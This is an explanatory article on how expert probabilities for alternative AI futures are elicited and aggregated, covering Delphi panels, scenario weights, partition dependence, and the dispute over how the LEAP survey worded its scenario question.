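# Aggregating expert probabilities over alternative AI futures: Delphi panels and scenario weights

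## What Delphi panels and scenario weights are, and what an average of them says

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for judgements, usually numerical, on questions that data and theory cannot yet settle. In forecasting artificial intelligence (AI), researchers write short descriptions of several possible futures, called scenarios, ask a panel of experts how probable each one is, and publish the panel's average. An expert's scenario weights are the probabilities that expert gives to all the scenarios in a set, and they add up to 100%. Some panels use the Delphi method, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their answers.

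Suppose ten experts weigh three futures for 2030: slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Here are two panels that could result.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed panel, all ten experts | 42.5% | 15% | 42.5% |
| Split panel, five experts | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Split panel, the other five | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Average of either panel | 42.5% | 15% | 42.5% |

Every expert in the agreed panel holds the average view, which gives slow and rapid progress similar chances. Nobody in the split panel holds it, because half the experts give rapid progress a 5% chance and the other half give it 80%. A minister who sees only the bottom row cannot tell which panel produced it. The difference matters because the split panel has a disagreement to investigate and the agreed panel does not. Finding out why the two halves differ might move the forecast for rapid progress most of the way to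 80% or to 5%.

Expert opinion on AI could split in this way. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. They attribute part of the gap to differing definitions, but think a substantial part remains once everyone uses the same ones.

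### How a Delphi panel works

The Delphi method began in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that advised the Air Force. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to damage the United States beyond repair. The panel was made up of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further questionnaires, the range narrowed to 167 to 360, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The work stayed secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer then described it openly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), which gave the aim as the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts.

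The Delphi method was meant to replace the committee. Dalkey complained in *The Delphi Method* (1969) that the person who talks most in a meeting sways the group, though talking a lot has little to do with knowing a lot. Delphi differs from a committee in three ways. Experts reply by questionnaire, without knowing who gave which answer, which reduces the influence of dominant personalities. Between rounds, the organisers circulate a controlled summary, which keeps out talk that serves members' own interests. The group's answer is a statistic calculated from the individual answers, so nobody has to give way to produce it.

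*Analysis of the Future* (Helmer, 1967) illustrates the procedure with a question about AI: in what year would a machine understand standard IQ tests and score above 150? The first answers ran as late as 2100. In the second round, the experts saw the median (the middle answer) and the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers) and were invited to revise their own. Anyone whose new answer fell outside that range had to say why. In the third round, the experts read a summary of those reasons and revised again, and those still outside the range explained why the opposing argument had not persuaded them. In the fourth round, the experts read these criticisms and gave their final answers, which had a median of 1990 and an interquartile range of 1985 to 2000.

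Helmer presumed that convincing arguments had narrowed the range of answers. But he also noticed that experts without strong convictions moved towards the middle because they had to justify extreme answers, which is different from being persuaded. On a few questions, the answers clustered around two values, as if two schools of thought had formed. Helmer suspected that the schools relied on different data or interpreted the same data differently.

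Modern guides disagree about when to stop. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a page from a forecasting textbook, has the organiser repeat the rounds until the group reaches a satisfactory level of consensus. Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, would stop once the answers are stable, usually after three rounds, whether or not the panellists agree. They argue that if panellists have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts, holding further rounds to try to force a consensus would be a mistake. Under their rule, the split panel is an acceptable final result.

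### Weighing scenarios and forecasting a date

Each expert answers Helmer's IQ question with a single year, which doesn't show how sure the expert is. Early RAND work lost this information even when experts gave probabilities. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), experts gave probabilities that a development would arrive in each of several periods. The researchers then reduced each expert's probabilities to one year, the year by which the development had an even chance of having happened. For reliable weather forecasts, the median of these years was 1975 and the interquartile range was 1972 to 1988. That range measures how much the years varied between experts, not each expert's own uncertainty. A panel whose members were each unsure by half a century could have produced the same range.

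Scenario weights record how unsure an expert is as well as what she expects, as when she answers 42.5%, 15% and 42.5% for three scenarios. The same RAND study contains an early example. Its panel on war prevention estimated how a major war would start, if one did: 11% for inadvertence, 45% for the escalation of a political crisis, 37% for rising violence in a minor war already under way, and 7% for a surprise attack during a period of calm. Gordon and Helmer printed one figure for each route and no range, so readers cannot tell whether the whole panel leaned towards a political crisis or whether half thought a crisis almost certain to be the cause and the other half dismissed the idea.

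The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents four scenarios for AI progress by 2030 that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up. In the first, progress stalls. AI systems in 2030 quickly do a range of tasks that would take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need detailed prompting and review. This could happen because larger training runs bring smaller gains, computing resources run short, investment falls or no major new algorithms appear. The OECD's analysis treats all four scenarios as plausible. Scenario weights go beyond plausibility by estimating how likely each scenario is.

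An expert's weights must add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering another. A summary that treats each scenario separately can break this link. If three experts answer 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for every scenario is 30%, and the medians add up to 90%. Averaging can also mislead when each expert's weights are first reduced to a single expected score. Suppose slow progress is scored as 1, moderate as 2 and rapid as 3. Half the split panel would answer 1.25 and half 2.75. The average is 2, which looks like a forecast of moderate progress, although each of the ten experts gives moderate progress only 15%. Averaging the weights themselves still gives the two extremes the most weight, but it doesn't show which experts favor which.

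### The split panel in figures

The mean is the ordinary average. To find the median, put the answers in order and take the middle one or, with an even number of answers, the point halfway between the middle two. The quartiles cut the ordered answers into quarters: the lower quartile is the median of the bottom half, the upper quartile the median of the top half, and the interquartile range runs from one to the other. (Statisticians use several slightly different conventions for small groups.)

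For slow progress, five members of the split panel answer 5% and five answer 80%. The mean is 42.5%, and so is the median, which lies halfway between the fifth and sixth answers in ascending order. The interquartile range runs from 5% to 80%. The figures for rapid progress are the same. For moderate progress, the mean, median and quartiles are all 15%, so the interquartile range is zero. In the agreed panel, it is zero for every scenario. The interquartile range therefore distinguishes the two panels where the mean and median do not, and it takes one extra line in a report.

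The median is also fragile here. If an eleventh expert joins the five who expect slow progress, the median for slow progress rises from 42.5% to 80%, while the mean rises only to about 46%. Helmer's rule for collecting reasons works even less well. The rule requires an explanation from anyone whose answer is outside the interquartile range, but on the split panel all ten answers are exactly on the edges of that range. Nobody has to explain their answer, even though explanations would be most useful on this panel.

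A wide interquartile range also doesn't prove that a panel has split into camps, meaning clusters of experts with similar weights. Suppose ten other experts all give moderate progress 15%, and their weights for slow progress are 0, 2, 5, 20, 35, 50, 65, 80, 83 and 85%, with the remainder on rapid progress. The mean and median are both 42.5%, and the quartiles are 5% and 80%, the same as for the split panel. Yet four of the ten hold intermediate views. Both panels have a wide spread, meaning their answers differ a lot, but only the split panel is polarised, meaning its experts form separate clusters with few or none between them. Telling the two patterns apart requires the individual answers, and because real answers are messier, it may also take a statistical test to be confident of the difference.

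The agreed and split panels also differ in where their uncertainty comes from. Within-expert uncertainty is how unsure each expert is about the outcome; between-expert disagreement is how far the experts' probabilities lie apart. For a single scenario, simple arithmetic separates the two. If a scenario has probability *p*, statisticians measure the uncertainty about whether it will happen by its variance, *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero for a certainty and peaks at 0.25 for an even chance. Write *p̄* for the panel's mean probability and *pᵢ* for the probability that expert *i* gives. Then

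*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + average of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)².

The left side is the uncertainty in the published average. The first term on the right is within-expert uncertainty, and the second is between-expert disagreement. For slow progress, the left side is 0.425 × 0.575, or 0.244, on both panels. On the agreed panel, all of it is within-expert uncertainty. On the split panel, within-expert uncertainty averages only 0.104, and disagreement accounts for the other 0.141 (the figures are rounded), which is more than half of the total.

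### A best forecast or a map of opinion

Does it matter that the average drops this information? That depends on what the panel is for.

Someone who needs a single probability, to price an insurance contract or to feed into a model, has good reason to use the average. Dalkey listed replacing diverse individual answers with a single representative opinion among the major advantages of a group answer. He also pointed out that the error of the mean is never larger than the average error of the individual answers. The same holds for probabilities if the error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the scenario came true and 0 if it did not. Suppose progress turns out slow. Five members of the split panel have an error of 0.04 and five have an error of 0.90, which averages 0.47, while the panel's mean has an error of 0.33. The difference is 0.141, exactly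 the disagreement term from the formula above, and it would be the same if progress turned out not to be slow. The further apart the experts are, the more a user gains by averaging them instead of picking one at random. The five who were right still have a much smaller error than the mean, but nobody knew beforehand which five they would be.

Researchers disagree about whether Delphi rounds improve on a plain average of first answers. Rowe and Wright count twelve studies in favour of Delphi and two against. Sackman (1974) was much harsher, judging conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published. The twelve-to-two count is probably weaker evidence when the subject is AI in 2030 because, as Rowe and Wright concede, studies of the method have tended to use students instead of experts.

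Other panels are run to find out what experts think. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 to learn how opinion was distributed, because some people feared machines of human-level intelligence within decades while others dismissed them as science fiction. Sarma and colleagues argue that policymakers similarly need to know whether experts differ about facts, theoretical models or values. "Structured disagreement matters more than consensus," they write. For that purpose the split panel's average is close to useless, because none of the ten experts holds the view it describes. A useful summary would give both sets of weights, the number of experts behind each, and their reasons.

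Among Delphi's founders, Gordon and Helmer defined forecasting as mapping out possible futures rather than predicting a single one, yet they summarised most of their results as medians and quartiles. Critics told them that this was unfair to the far-out predictor, who might turn out to be right. They partly agreed, conceding that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions, even if that took another round. Dalkey (1967) insisted in *Delphi* that the method makes no particular attempt at unanimity and that a spread of final answers is normal. In a footnote two years later, he asked whether a decision-maker should see the full distribution of answers, together with each respondent's own range of uncertainty, but he left the question open. One practical reason to lean towards yes is that a reader who has only the average cannot recover the ten sets of weights behind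 it, while the average is easy to calculate from the weights.

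## Choosing the futures and deciding whether to give them probabilities

An expert's weights must add up to 100%, which makes sense only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover every possible future. If AI progress slows in one scenario and AI puts millions of people out of work in another, both could come true. An expert might consistently give each a 60% chance, and making the two share 100% would distort both answers. If the set leaves out a future to which she gives a 20% chance, she has to move that 20% onto the listed scenarios, giving them more weight than she thinks they should have.

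The futures also need a common date, because slow progress up to 2030 is compatible with rapid progress by 2035. When that date arrives, people have to be able to tell which future they are in. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, makes this easier by building its AI scenarios from conditions with thresholds. For instance, AI research counts as automated if AI agents can make the whole process at least three times faster. Without thresholds, five experts who give "rapid progress" 80% and five who give it 5% may expect the same events and differ only over what to call them. Two experts who both answer 40% may also expect different events.

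Many scenario sets aren't designed to meet these conditions. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for British policymakers and warns that they are not mutually exclusive, since the real future will include elements of each. Weights adding up to 100% would have no clear meaning for these five scenarios as written.

### Stories and the classes they stand for

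Scenario writers add detail because it makes a future easier to imagine, but every added claim lowers the probability that the whole story comes true. A story of ten claims, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, starts from nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI research becomes automated and whether one developer leads by a year. These allow 512 combinations, and if all were equally likely, each would have a chance of about 0.2%. The finished stories are more specific still. In one called "Plateau", shares in the top AI chipmaker jump by 20%. An expert who took every such detail literally would have to give all the stories weights close to zero.

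*Global-Change Scenarios*, a report of the US Climate Change Science Program, describes two ways a scenario can be detailed without becoming very improbable. First, a few deep uncertainties may drive most of the details. If AI progress stalls, for example, investment is likely to fall too, so adding falling investment to the scenario lowers its probability only a little. Second, details may stand for ranges, as when 4% economic growth represents any growth that counts as high. A weight then applies to what the report calls a "thick slice" of futures, meaning all those that resemble the scenario more than they resemble any other in the set.

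Reading weights this way covers every possible future, since each one resembles some scenario most, but the boundaries between scenarios stay unclear. "Plateau" has two endings, and in one of them a huge training run in 2027 produces a system that works reliably over longer periods and revives the excitement about AI. An expert who expects that outcome could reasonably assign it to "Plateau" or to one of the Centre's faster futures. Anyone who wants weights on stories like these should print next to each story a definition of the broad class of futures it represents, and ask experts to weight the class.

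### Whether to weigh scenarios at all

Climate researchers argued in 2001 about whether to give scenarios probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, had published 40 scenarios of twenty-first-century greenhouse-gas emissions in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The report called all 40 equally valid and gave none a probability. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, answered that researchers should study all potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely.

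The IPCC (2007) later summarised the arguments for and against weights. Supporters say that if experts don't supply weights, decision-makers will, without the techniques experts use to control known biases in judgement. Opponents reply that researchers don't know, or don't agree on, the right models and how their parts interact, so a precise probability may misrepresent how little anyone knows.

Planners also do without weights because they use scenarios to test plans. If a policy works in all five futures, a minister can adopt it without knowing which is most likely. The Government Office for Science takes this view and treats the likelihood of its scenarios as outside the scope of its work. Sarma and colleagues apply the same reasoning to forecasts of very capable AI. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan because the consequences would be so serious, without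 first agreeing on its probability.

*Preparing for the Age of AI*, from Germany's appliedAI Institute, lists 33 measures for European governments and organisations and marks 20 of them as worth taking whether AI progress stalls, continues or accelerates. Deciding to take those 20 doesn't require weights on the three futures. The other 13 depend on what happens, and five of them, including emergency tax measures, are only for accelerated progress. A finance ministry deciding how much to spend on those five needs some idea of how likely acceleration is.

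The history of the emissions scenarios also supports Schneider on one point. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, many later users assumed the probabilities they needed, by counting scenarios or by spreading probability evenly over the whole range. They did this even though the developers had denied that "equally sound" meant "equally likely". Counting makes the odds depend on how many variants the writers happened to produce. In the British set, AI progress slows in two of the five futures and takes off in one, so a reader who counts would give a slowdown 40% and a take-off 20%, although the Office gives no odds.

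*Global-Change Scenarios* accepts the other objections only in part. One is that publishing probabilities may change what people do and so change the outcome, but scenarios without probabilities can influence people too. Another is that social and economic futures are unknowable. The report answers that forecasters routinely make probabilistic projections of population and economic growth, and that weaker knowledge calls for wider ranges, though very wide ranges may be of little use. It concludes that the case for probabilities is strongest when a scenario is mainly one number, such as emissions, and weakest for detailed narratives. The case is also stronger when the audience is large and varied, because the developers can't explain their thinking to each user in person.

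AI scenarios tend to be detailed stories written for a large audience, so these two considerations conflict. A reasonable compromise is to assign weights to a few broad levels of AI capability and leave the stories within each level unweighted. If experts never put numbers on the futures, nobody can see whether they agree, a problem that was hardly discussed in the climate debate.

### How the list of futures moves the answers

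The probabilities people give to futures depend partly on how many options they see, an effect psychologists call partition dependence. In a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, some participants judged the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week. Others judged the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The event is the same, but the first wording suggests two possibilities (it will or it won't) and the second suggests seven. Across three questions of this kind, 19% of the 41 people who saw the first type of wording gave exactly the answer that treats every option in the longer list as equally likely (one in seven for the Sunday question), compared with 49% of the 53 who saw the second type. The effect remained when participants had some information to go on. After they read part of a recommendation letter, their median estimate of a job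 candidate's chances was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the wording that suggested the longer list.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of these experiments with 603 Americans. They found the effect again in most of the probability questions, though it was weaker. They found no consistent effect in one of the three original questions or in an experiment where people chose between bets.

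Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), studied the method that scenario panels use, in which an analyst lists exclusive and exhaustive events and asks for a probability on each. Two of their five studies found that people's probabilities drift towards equal weights, both for separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity. Two more found that the drift weakens as people know more about the subject, and the fifth found it even among leading experts in decision analysis. Fox and Clemen's explanation is that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. The mathematical model of probability judgement in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* also predicts a stronger pull towards equal probabilities where people know less. AI experts know a lot about current systems, but nobody has much experience of forecasting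 2030, so their probabilities probably drift towards equal weights too.

Clemen and Ulu's *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a mixture of the support a person sees for an event and a prior belief that all the listed events are equally likely. A simple version for *n* futures is

reported weight = (1 − *w*) × considered belief + *w* × 1/*n*,

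where *w* is the strength of the pull. Suppose an expert would, on full reflection, give slow progress 10%, moderate 30% and rapid 60%, and suppose *w* is 0.3 (a value chosen for illustration). Researchers first show her three futures. Then they show her five, with two versions of slow progress, two of moderate and one of rapid, roughly as in the British set. She divides her belief equally between the two versions of each.

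| | Considered belief | Reported on a list of three | Reported on a list of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10% | 17% | 19% (two futures) |
| Moderate | 30% | 31% | 33% (two futures) |
| Rapid | 60% | 52% | 48% (one future) |

Her view of AI hasn't changed, but her probability for rapid progress has fallen four points because the researchers split the other two classes. For someone with no view at all, it would fall from 33% to 20%.

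The same pull makes experts look more alike. In the split panel, half the members gave rapid progress 80% and half gave it 5%. If those were their considered beliefs, they would report 66% and 13.5% when given a list of three futures. The gap shrinks from 75 points to 52.5, and the variance between experts falls by about half. This calculation assumes the pull is equally strong for everyone, which is probably false. A survey team can easily check for the pull by showing half the panel three futures and the other half five, then comparing the totals for each class.

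### Who chose the futures, and who weighed them

The Government Office for Science built its first set of AI futures in 2023, with the help of more than 70 experts. It took five uncertainties, such as AI capability and international cooperation, and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. It removed the implausible or incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Because they were choosing for variety, the vote doesn't show which future they expected. The 2026 edition uses the same method with six uncertainties and groups its five futures by three levels of AI capability in 2030: AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. Experts could assign probabilities to these three levels far more easily than to the five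 futures.

The Centre for Future Generations discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent or implausible, and also dropped some that it considered less relevant to policy. In one of these, powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The Centre says it left this future out to keep the set manageable and to focus on misuse, "not because it is unlikely". That is sensible for a set meant to provoke discussion. But if a panel assigned probabilities to the same set, an expert who expected the missing future could not give it any weight, and the published average would overstate the chance of other futures.

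Only the appliedAI Institute gives its futures probabilities. It assigns 5% to a plateau in AI capability over 36 months, 50% to continued progress at the recent pace and 45% to acceleration. The three futures differ only in the speed of technical progress, and the institute presents them as mutually exclusive and exhaustive, reasoning that one of them will describe events most closely. The set therefore comes close to meeting the conditions for weights, but some of its markers are open to dispute. On a test of practical programming, continued progress means a score approaching 90% and acceleration a score above 95%, so a score of 93% would fall between the two. In the plateau scenario, scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 stall below 50%, which on a literal reading is no longer possible, because the institute itself lists a system that had already reached 84.6%.

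The weights are the institute's own assessment. Its staff follow four drivers of progress (new model designs, AI agents, the automation of research, and robotics) and combine the evidence into probabilities. They justify the 5% by citing strong progress on all four and more than $600 billion of investment in 2026, and they add that no serious AI researcher predicts stagnation. These are good reasons for a low probability, but they would support 2% or 10% equally well. Because the figures come from one institute, they also don't show how much experts disagree.

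*Global-Change Scenarios* warns that readers given three futures tend to ignore the two extremes and treat the middle one as a confident forecast. Many developers of numerical scenarios prefer an even number for that reason.

### LEAP's scenarios and the missing stagnation

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, also uses three futures: slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. The futures describe what AI can do, whether or not people have adopted it. A capability counts if a system can do the task about as reliably as a professional and for no more than a professional's pay.

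In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finds new cures for cancer on its own and outcompetes any human software engineer. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can also plan and book a family holiday, resolve most customer complaints and make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people. But cars cannot yet drive themselves everywhere, and AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems.

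In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, Yarrow argued that this floor was far too high. Yarrow considered the slow scenario close to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do most of what people can do), if not AGI outright. Yarrow wanted the lowest option to be a scenario in which progress more or less stops, as it does in one of the OECD's four scenarios. Yarrow also feared that offering only these three scenarios would anchor the panel's answers.

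One of the LEAP report's authors replied that respondents choose the scenario that *best matches* reality, so a future with less progress than "slow" still counts as slow. The team had to balance completeness against brevity, because a long list of scenarios tires respondents and makes their answers worse. The author added that other LEAP questions cover a wider range of outcomes. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, found the results reassuring. On average, panellists had expected only 28% of the panel to choose "slow" in 2030, which does not suggest that they saw it as an ambitious target. Yarrow answered that a figure of 95% could also have been called reassuring, as proof that the panel had seen past the framing. Measuring how much the framing mattered would require a second version of the question with different scenarios.

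The best-match reply deals with the formal gap but loses information. An expert who expects AI to stand still and one who expects dishwasher-loading robots both have to choose "slow", and the published figure does not distinguish them. Partition dependence may also matter. With three options, a panellist with no firm view gives "slow or slower" a third, but if stagnation were listed separately, she would give slow progress and stagnation a combined half.

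Events have since changed the argument. The evaluation group METR measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before AI fails half the time. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, according to the Government Office for Science. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, as METR (November 2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. These are test tasks with checkable answers, and freelance jobs are messier, but AI appears to have passed the slow scenario's mark for software about four years early. The line about difficult problems has aged badly too. In the same month, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis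 Conjecture proved!*

The appliedAI Institute reports that skills robots learn in simulation now transfer well to factories but much less well to homes. Yarrow noted in December 2025 that forecasts on the site Metaculus did not put robots capable of such household chores before mid-2032. So if progress had stopped at the end of 2026, the world of 2030 would have been ahead of the slow scenario in software and mathematics but probably behind it in household robotics. Two panellists could agree on these facts and still choose different scenarios because one cares more about software and the other about robots.

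Some panellists told the LEAP team that the slow scenario had already arrived, at about the time when Yarrow was describing the same scenario as nearly AGI. They disagreed about what AI could already do, but in answers to a question about 2030 this looks like a disagreement about the future. One commenter suggested defining slow progress as no significant improvement since 2025 and asking separately what AI can do now. The LEAP team had tried out versions with a section on current capabilities, but a team member pointed out that the extra length is a drawback. The section is probably worth the extra length for a panel that wants to know why its experts differ.

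## Wording the question so that the answer is a probability

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, their first report on LEAP's 339 experts, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published forecasts of what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. In November 2025, the average forecast was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. These figures look like the probabilities of the scenarios, but they are predicted vote shares. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to hold the vote in December 2030, with the LEAP panel or a similar one, and to score the forecasts against it.

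Yarrow, who had already objected to LEAP's slow scenario, noticed the mismatch. Titotal, another writer on the same forum, then separated three questions that the LEAP team had run together:

- The best-match question: how likely is it that AI progress will resemble the rapid scenario most?
- The winner question: how likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- The vote-share question: what percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

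In its survey, the LEAP team asked the vote-share question. In a footnote, the team described it as a question about the probability that panelists would choose each scenario, which titotal took to mean the winner question. In the main text, the team reported the answers as if it had asked the best-match question.

Yarrow pointed out that a candidate's forecast share of the vote is different from their chance of winning. If Joe Biden is forecast to get 55% of the vote, his chance of winning might be 70% or 90%.

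### The arithmetic of a vote share

Titotal imagines an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 20% to say so anyway. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

(Titotal arrives at 35%, from head counts that don't quite match these inputs.)

Her best answer depends on the scoring rule, the formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is known. Murphy and colleagues grade single-number estimates by squared error. The answer with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, which is 36%. Answering with her probability of rapid progress would raise her expected penalty from 0.087 to 0.104. Under absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, her best answer is the median, which is 20% because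 she thinks there is a 77% chance that the share will be 20%.

| What she is asked about rapid progress | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| Best-match question | 23% |
| Winner question | 23% |
| Vote-share question, squared error | 36% |
| Vote-share question, absolute error | 20% |

Her answer to the winner question equals her own probability of rapid progress because she is sure that most of the panel will judge correctly. If rapid progress happens, she expects "rapid" to win with 90% of the vote. If it doesn't, she expects "rapid" to get 20% and lose, because one of the other two scenarios must then get at least 40%. If she had less faith in the panel, and thought "rapid" had a 90% chance of winning the vote when progress was rapid and a 20% chance when it wasn't, her answer to the winner question would also be 36%.

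Yarrow gave the example of a survey that asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, has erupted again. Nearly all volcanologists will agree on the answer, so the share will be close to 0% or 100%. Yarrow reasoned that someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%, and someone who thinks it 49% likely should answer 0%. That is correct if answers are scored by absolute error, but under squared error they should answer 51% and 49%, so the vote share they give equals their probability.

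LEAP's 23% would therefore be a probability of rapid progress if its experts expected the 2030 panel to be unanimous and right. They had little reason to expect that, because AI scenarios leave far more room for argument than eruptions do. In 2025, people disagreed even about whether the slow scenario had already arrived.

### Doubt about the world and doubt about the judges

Suppose two experts both predict that 50% of the judges will choose "rapid". One thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and expects the judges to agree unanimously on whether it happened. The other thinks the descriptions are so vague that the judges will split evenly whatever happens. In Titotal's blunter version, the second expert regards the judges as monkeys who answer at random. Only the first expert's answer gives any information about how likely rapid progress is.

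This resembles the problem of telling an agreed panel from a split one, except that it arises within a single expert's answer. Publishing every individual answer would distinguish the two panels, but it doesn't help here.

A reader also cannot work out the experts' beliefs from the published figure. Suppose every expert gave the answer that minimized their expected squared error, and all had the same expectations about how the panel would vote. If they expected 90% of the panel to say "rapid" when progress was rapid and 20% when it wasn't, an average answer of 23% would mean that their average probability of rapid progress was only 4%. If they expected 90% and 10%, the same answer would mean 16%, and if they expected 60% and 5%, it would mean 33%.

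Vote shares can also make a panel look more united than it is. With titotal's figures of 90% and 20%, the two halves of the split panel, who put the probability of rapid progress at 80% and 5%, would predict vote shares of 76% and 23.5%. The gap between them would shrink from 75 points to 52.5. Scoring by absolute error can have the opposite effect. Two experts who think rapid progress 49% and 51% likely should then predict vote shares of 20% and 90%, so they would seem far apart even though they almost agree.

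All of this assumes that the experts did the arithmetic, and titotal doubts that many did. The question is three and a half pages long, mostly scenario descriptions, with no reminder at the end of what it asks for. Its introduction also tells respondents to "select which scenario, in sum, you feel best represents your views", which sounds like a request for their own opinion. One respondent who admitted to misreading the question, David Mathers, is a superforecaster, meaning someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The LEAP team dropped a different question, on AI in classrooms, because respondents had interpreted it in opposite ways. The 23% is probably an average of answers to two or three different questions, in unknown proportions.

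### Why ask about a panel at all

The LEAP team pays prizes for accuracy, so it needs an outcome to grade forecasts against. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a vote decides which one counts for scoring. Researchers use the term "intersubjective resolution" for scoring a forecast against other people's judgement instead of a measured fact. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a related difficulty with forecasts of human extinction and similar catastrophes, where feedback on accuracy is slow and stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

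Ezra Karger, who worked on both papers, gave titotal another reason for asking panelists to predict their peers' votes. A stubborn panelist might say "rapid" whatever happens. His own opinion is of little use, but he may know how his peers will vote, and researchers can reward him for predicting that correctly. A commenter on titotal's post added that survey researchers often ask people about others because it relieves the pressure to give a socially acceptable answer.

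These are good reasons to ask about a panel, but they don't require a vote share. The winner question also has an outcome, and Murphy and colleagues already grade probabilities with the Brier score, which is squared error applied to a yes-or-no event. An expert gets her best expected Brier score by giving the probability she believes, though Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top few forecasters can tempt people to exaggerate.

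Karger also thought the error had no large effect on the report, whose five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, and Titotal accepted that. The finding that most of the panel expects slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, for example, doesn't depend on this one question. But only a handful of the survey's 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and readers were likely to quote this one on its own.

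The LEAP team at first agreed only to add that the figures were about the "best matching" scenario, and one of the report's authors defended calling them probabilities. By early December 2025, after more discussion with titotal, the team had corrected both the report and its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. According to the new wording, the average expert thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This is accurate if the experts understood the question. But most readers wanted the probability of the rapid scenario, which can't be obtained by rewording the results after the survey.

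Titotal would ask three questions in future:

- What chance do you give slow, moderate and rapid progress?
- What is the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice?
- If progress turns out, in your own judgement, to be rapid, what percentage of the panel will say so? (And the same for the other scenarios.)

The answers to the first question are ordinary scenario weights, which nobody can score without a judge, but the answers to the second can be scored against the panel's vote. Comparing each expert's two answers would show which experts distrust the panel. An expert who answers 23% to the first question and 36% to the second thinks the panel may declare rapid progress when it hasn't happened.

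Titotal counts the third question as scoreable too, but scoring it would be awkward. Each expert would have to decide in 2030 whether progress had been rapid, and could choose the verdict that improved her score. The question is still worth asking without a prize, because it directly measures how much disagreement experts expect among the judges. If a survey has room for only two questions, the first two are the ones to keep. Titotal would also drop one of the scoreable questions if all three proved too complicated.

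### How later surveys asked

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) reused LEAP's three scenarios but changed the question. They asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030 and give the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. They told respondents to allow for both uncertainty about AI and disagreement among the panel's experts. The survey opened in October 2025, a month before the argument over LEAP began, so the change of wording was not simply a response to it.

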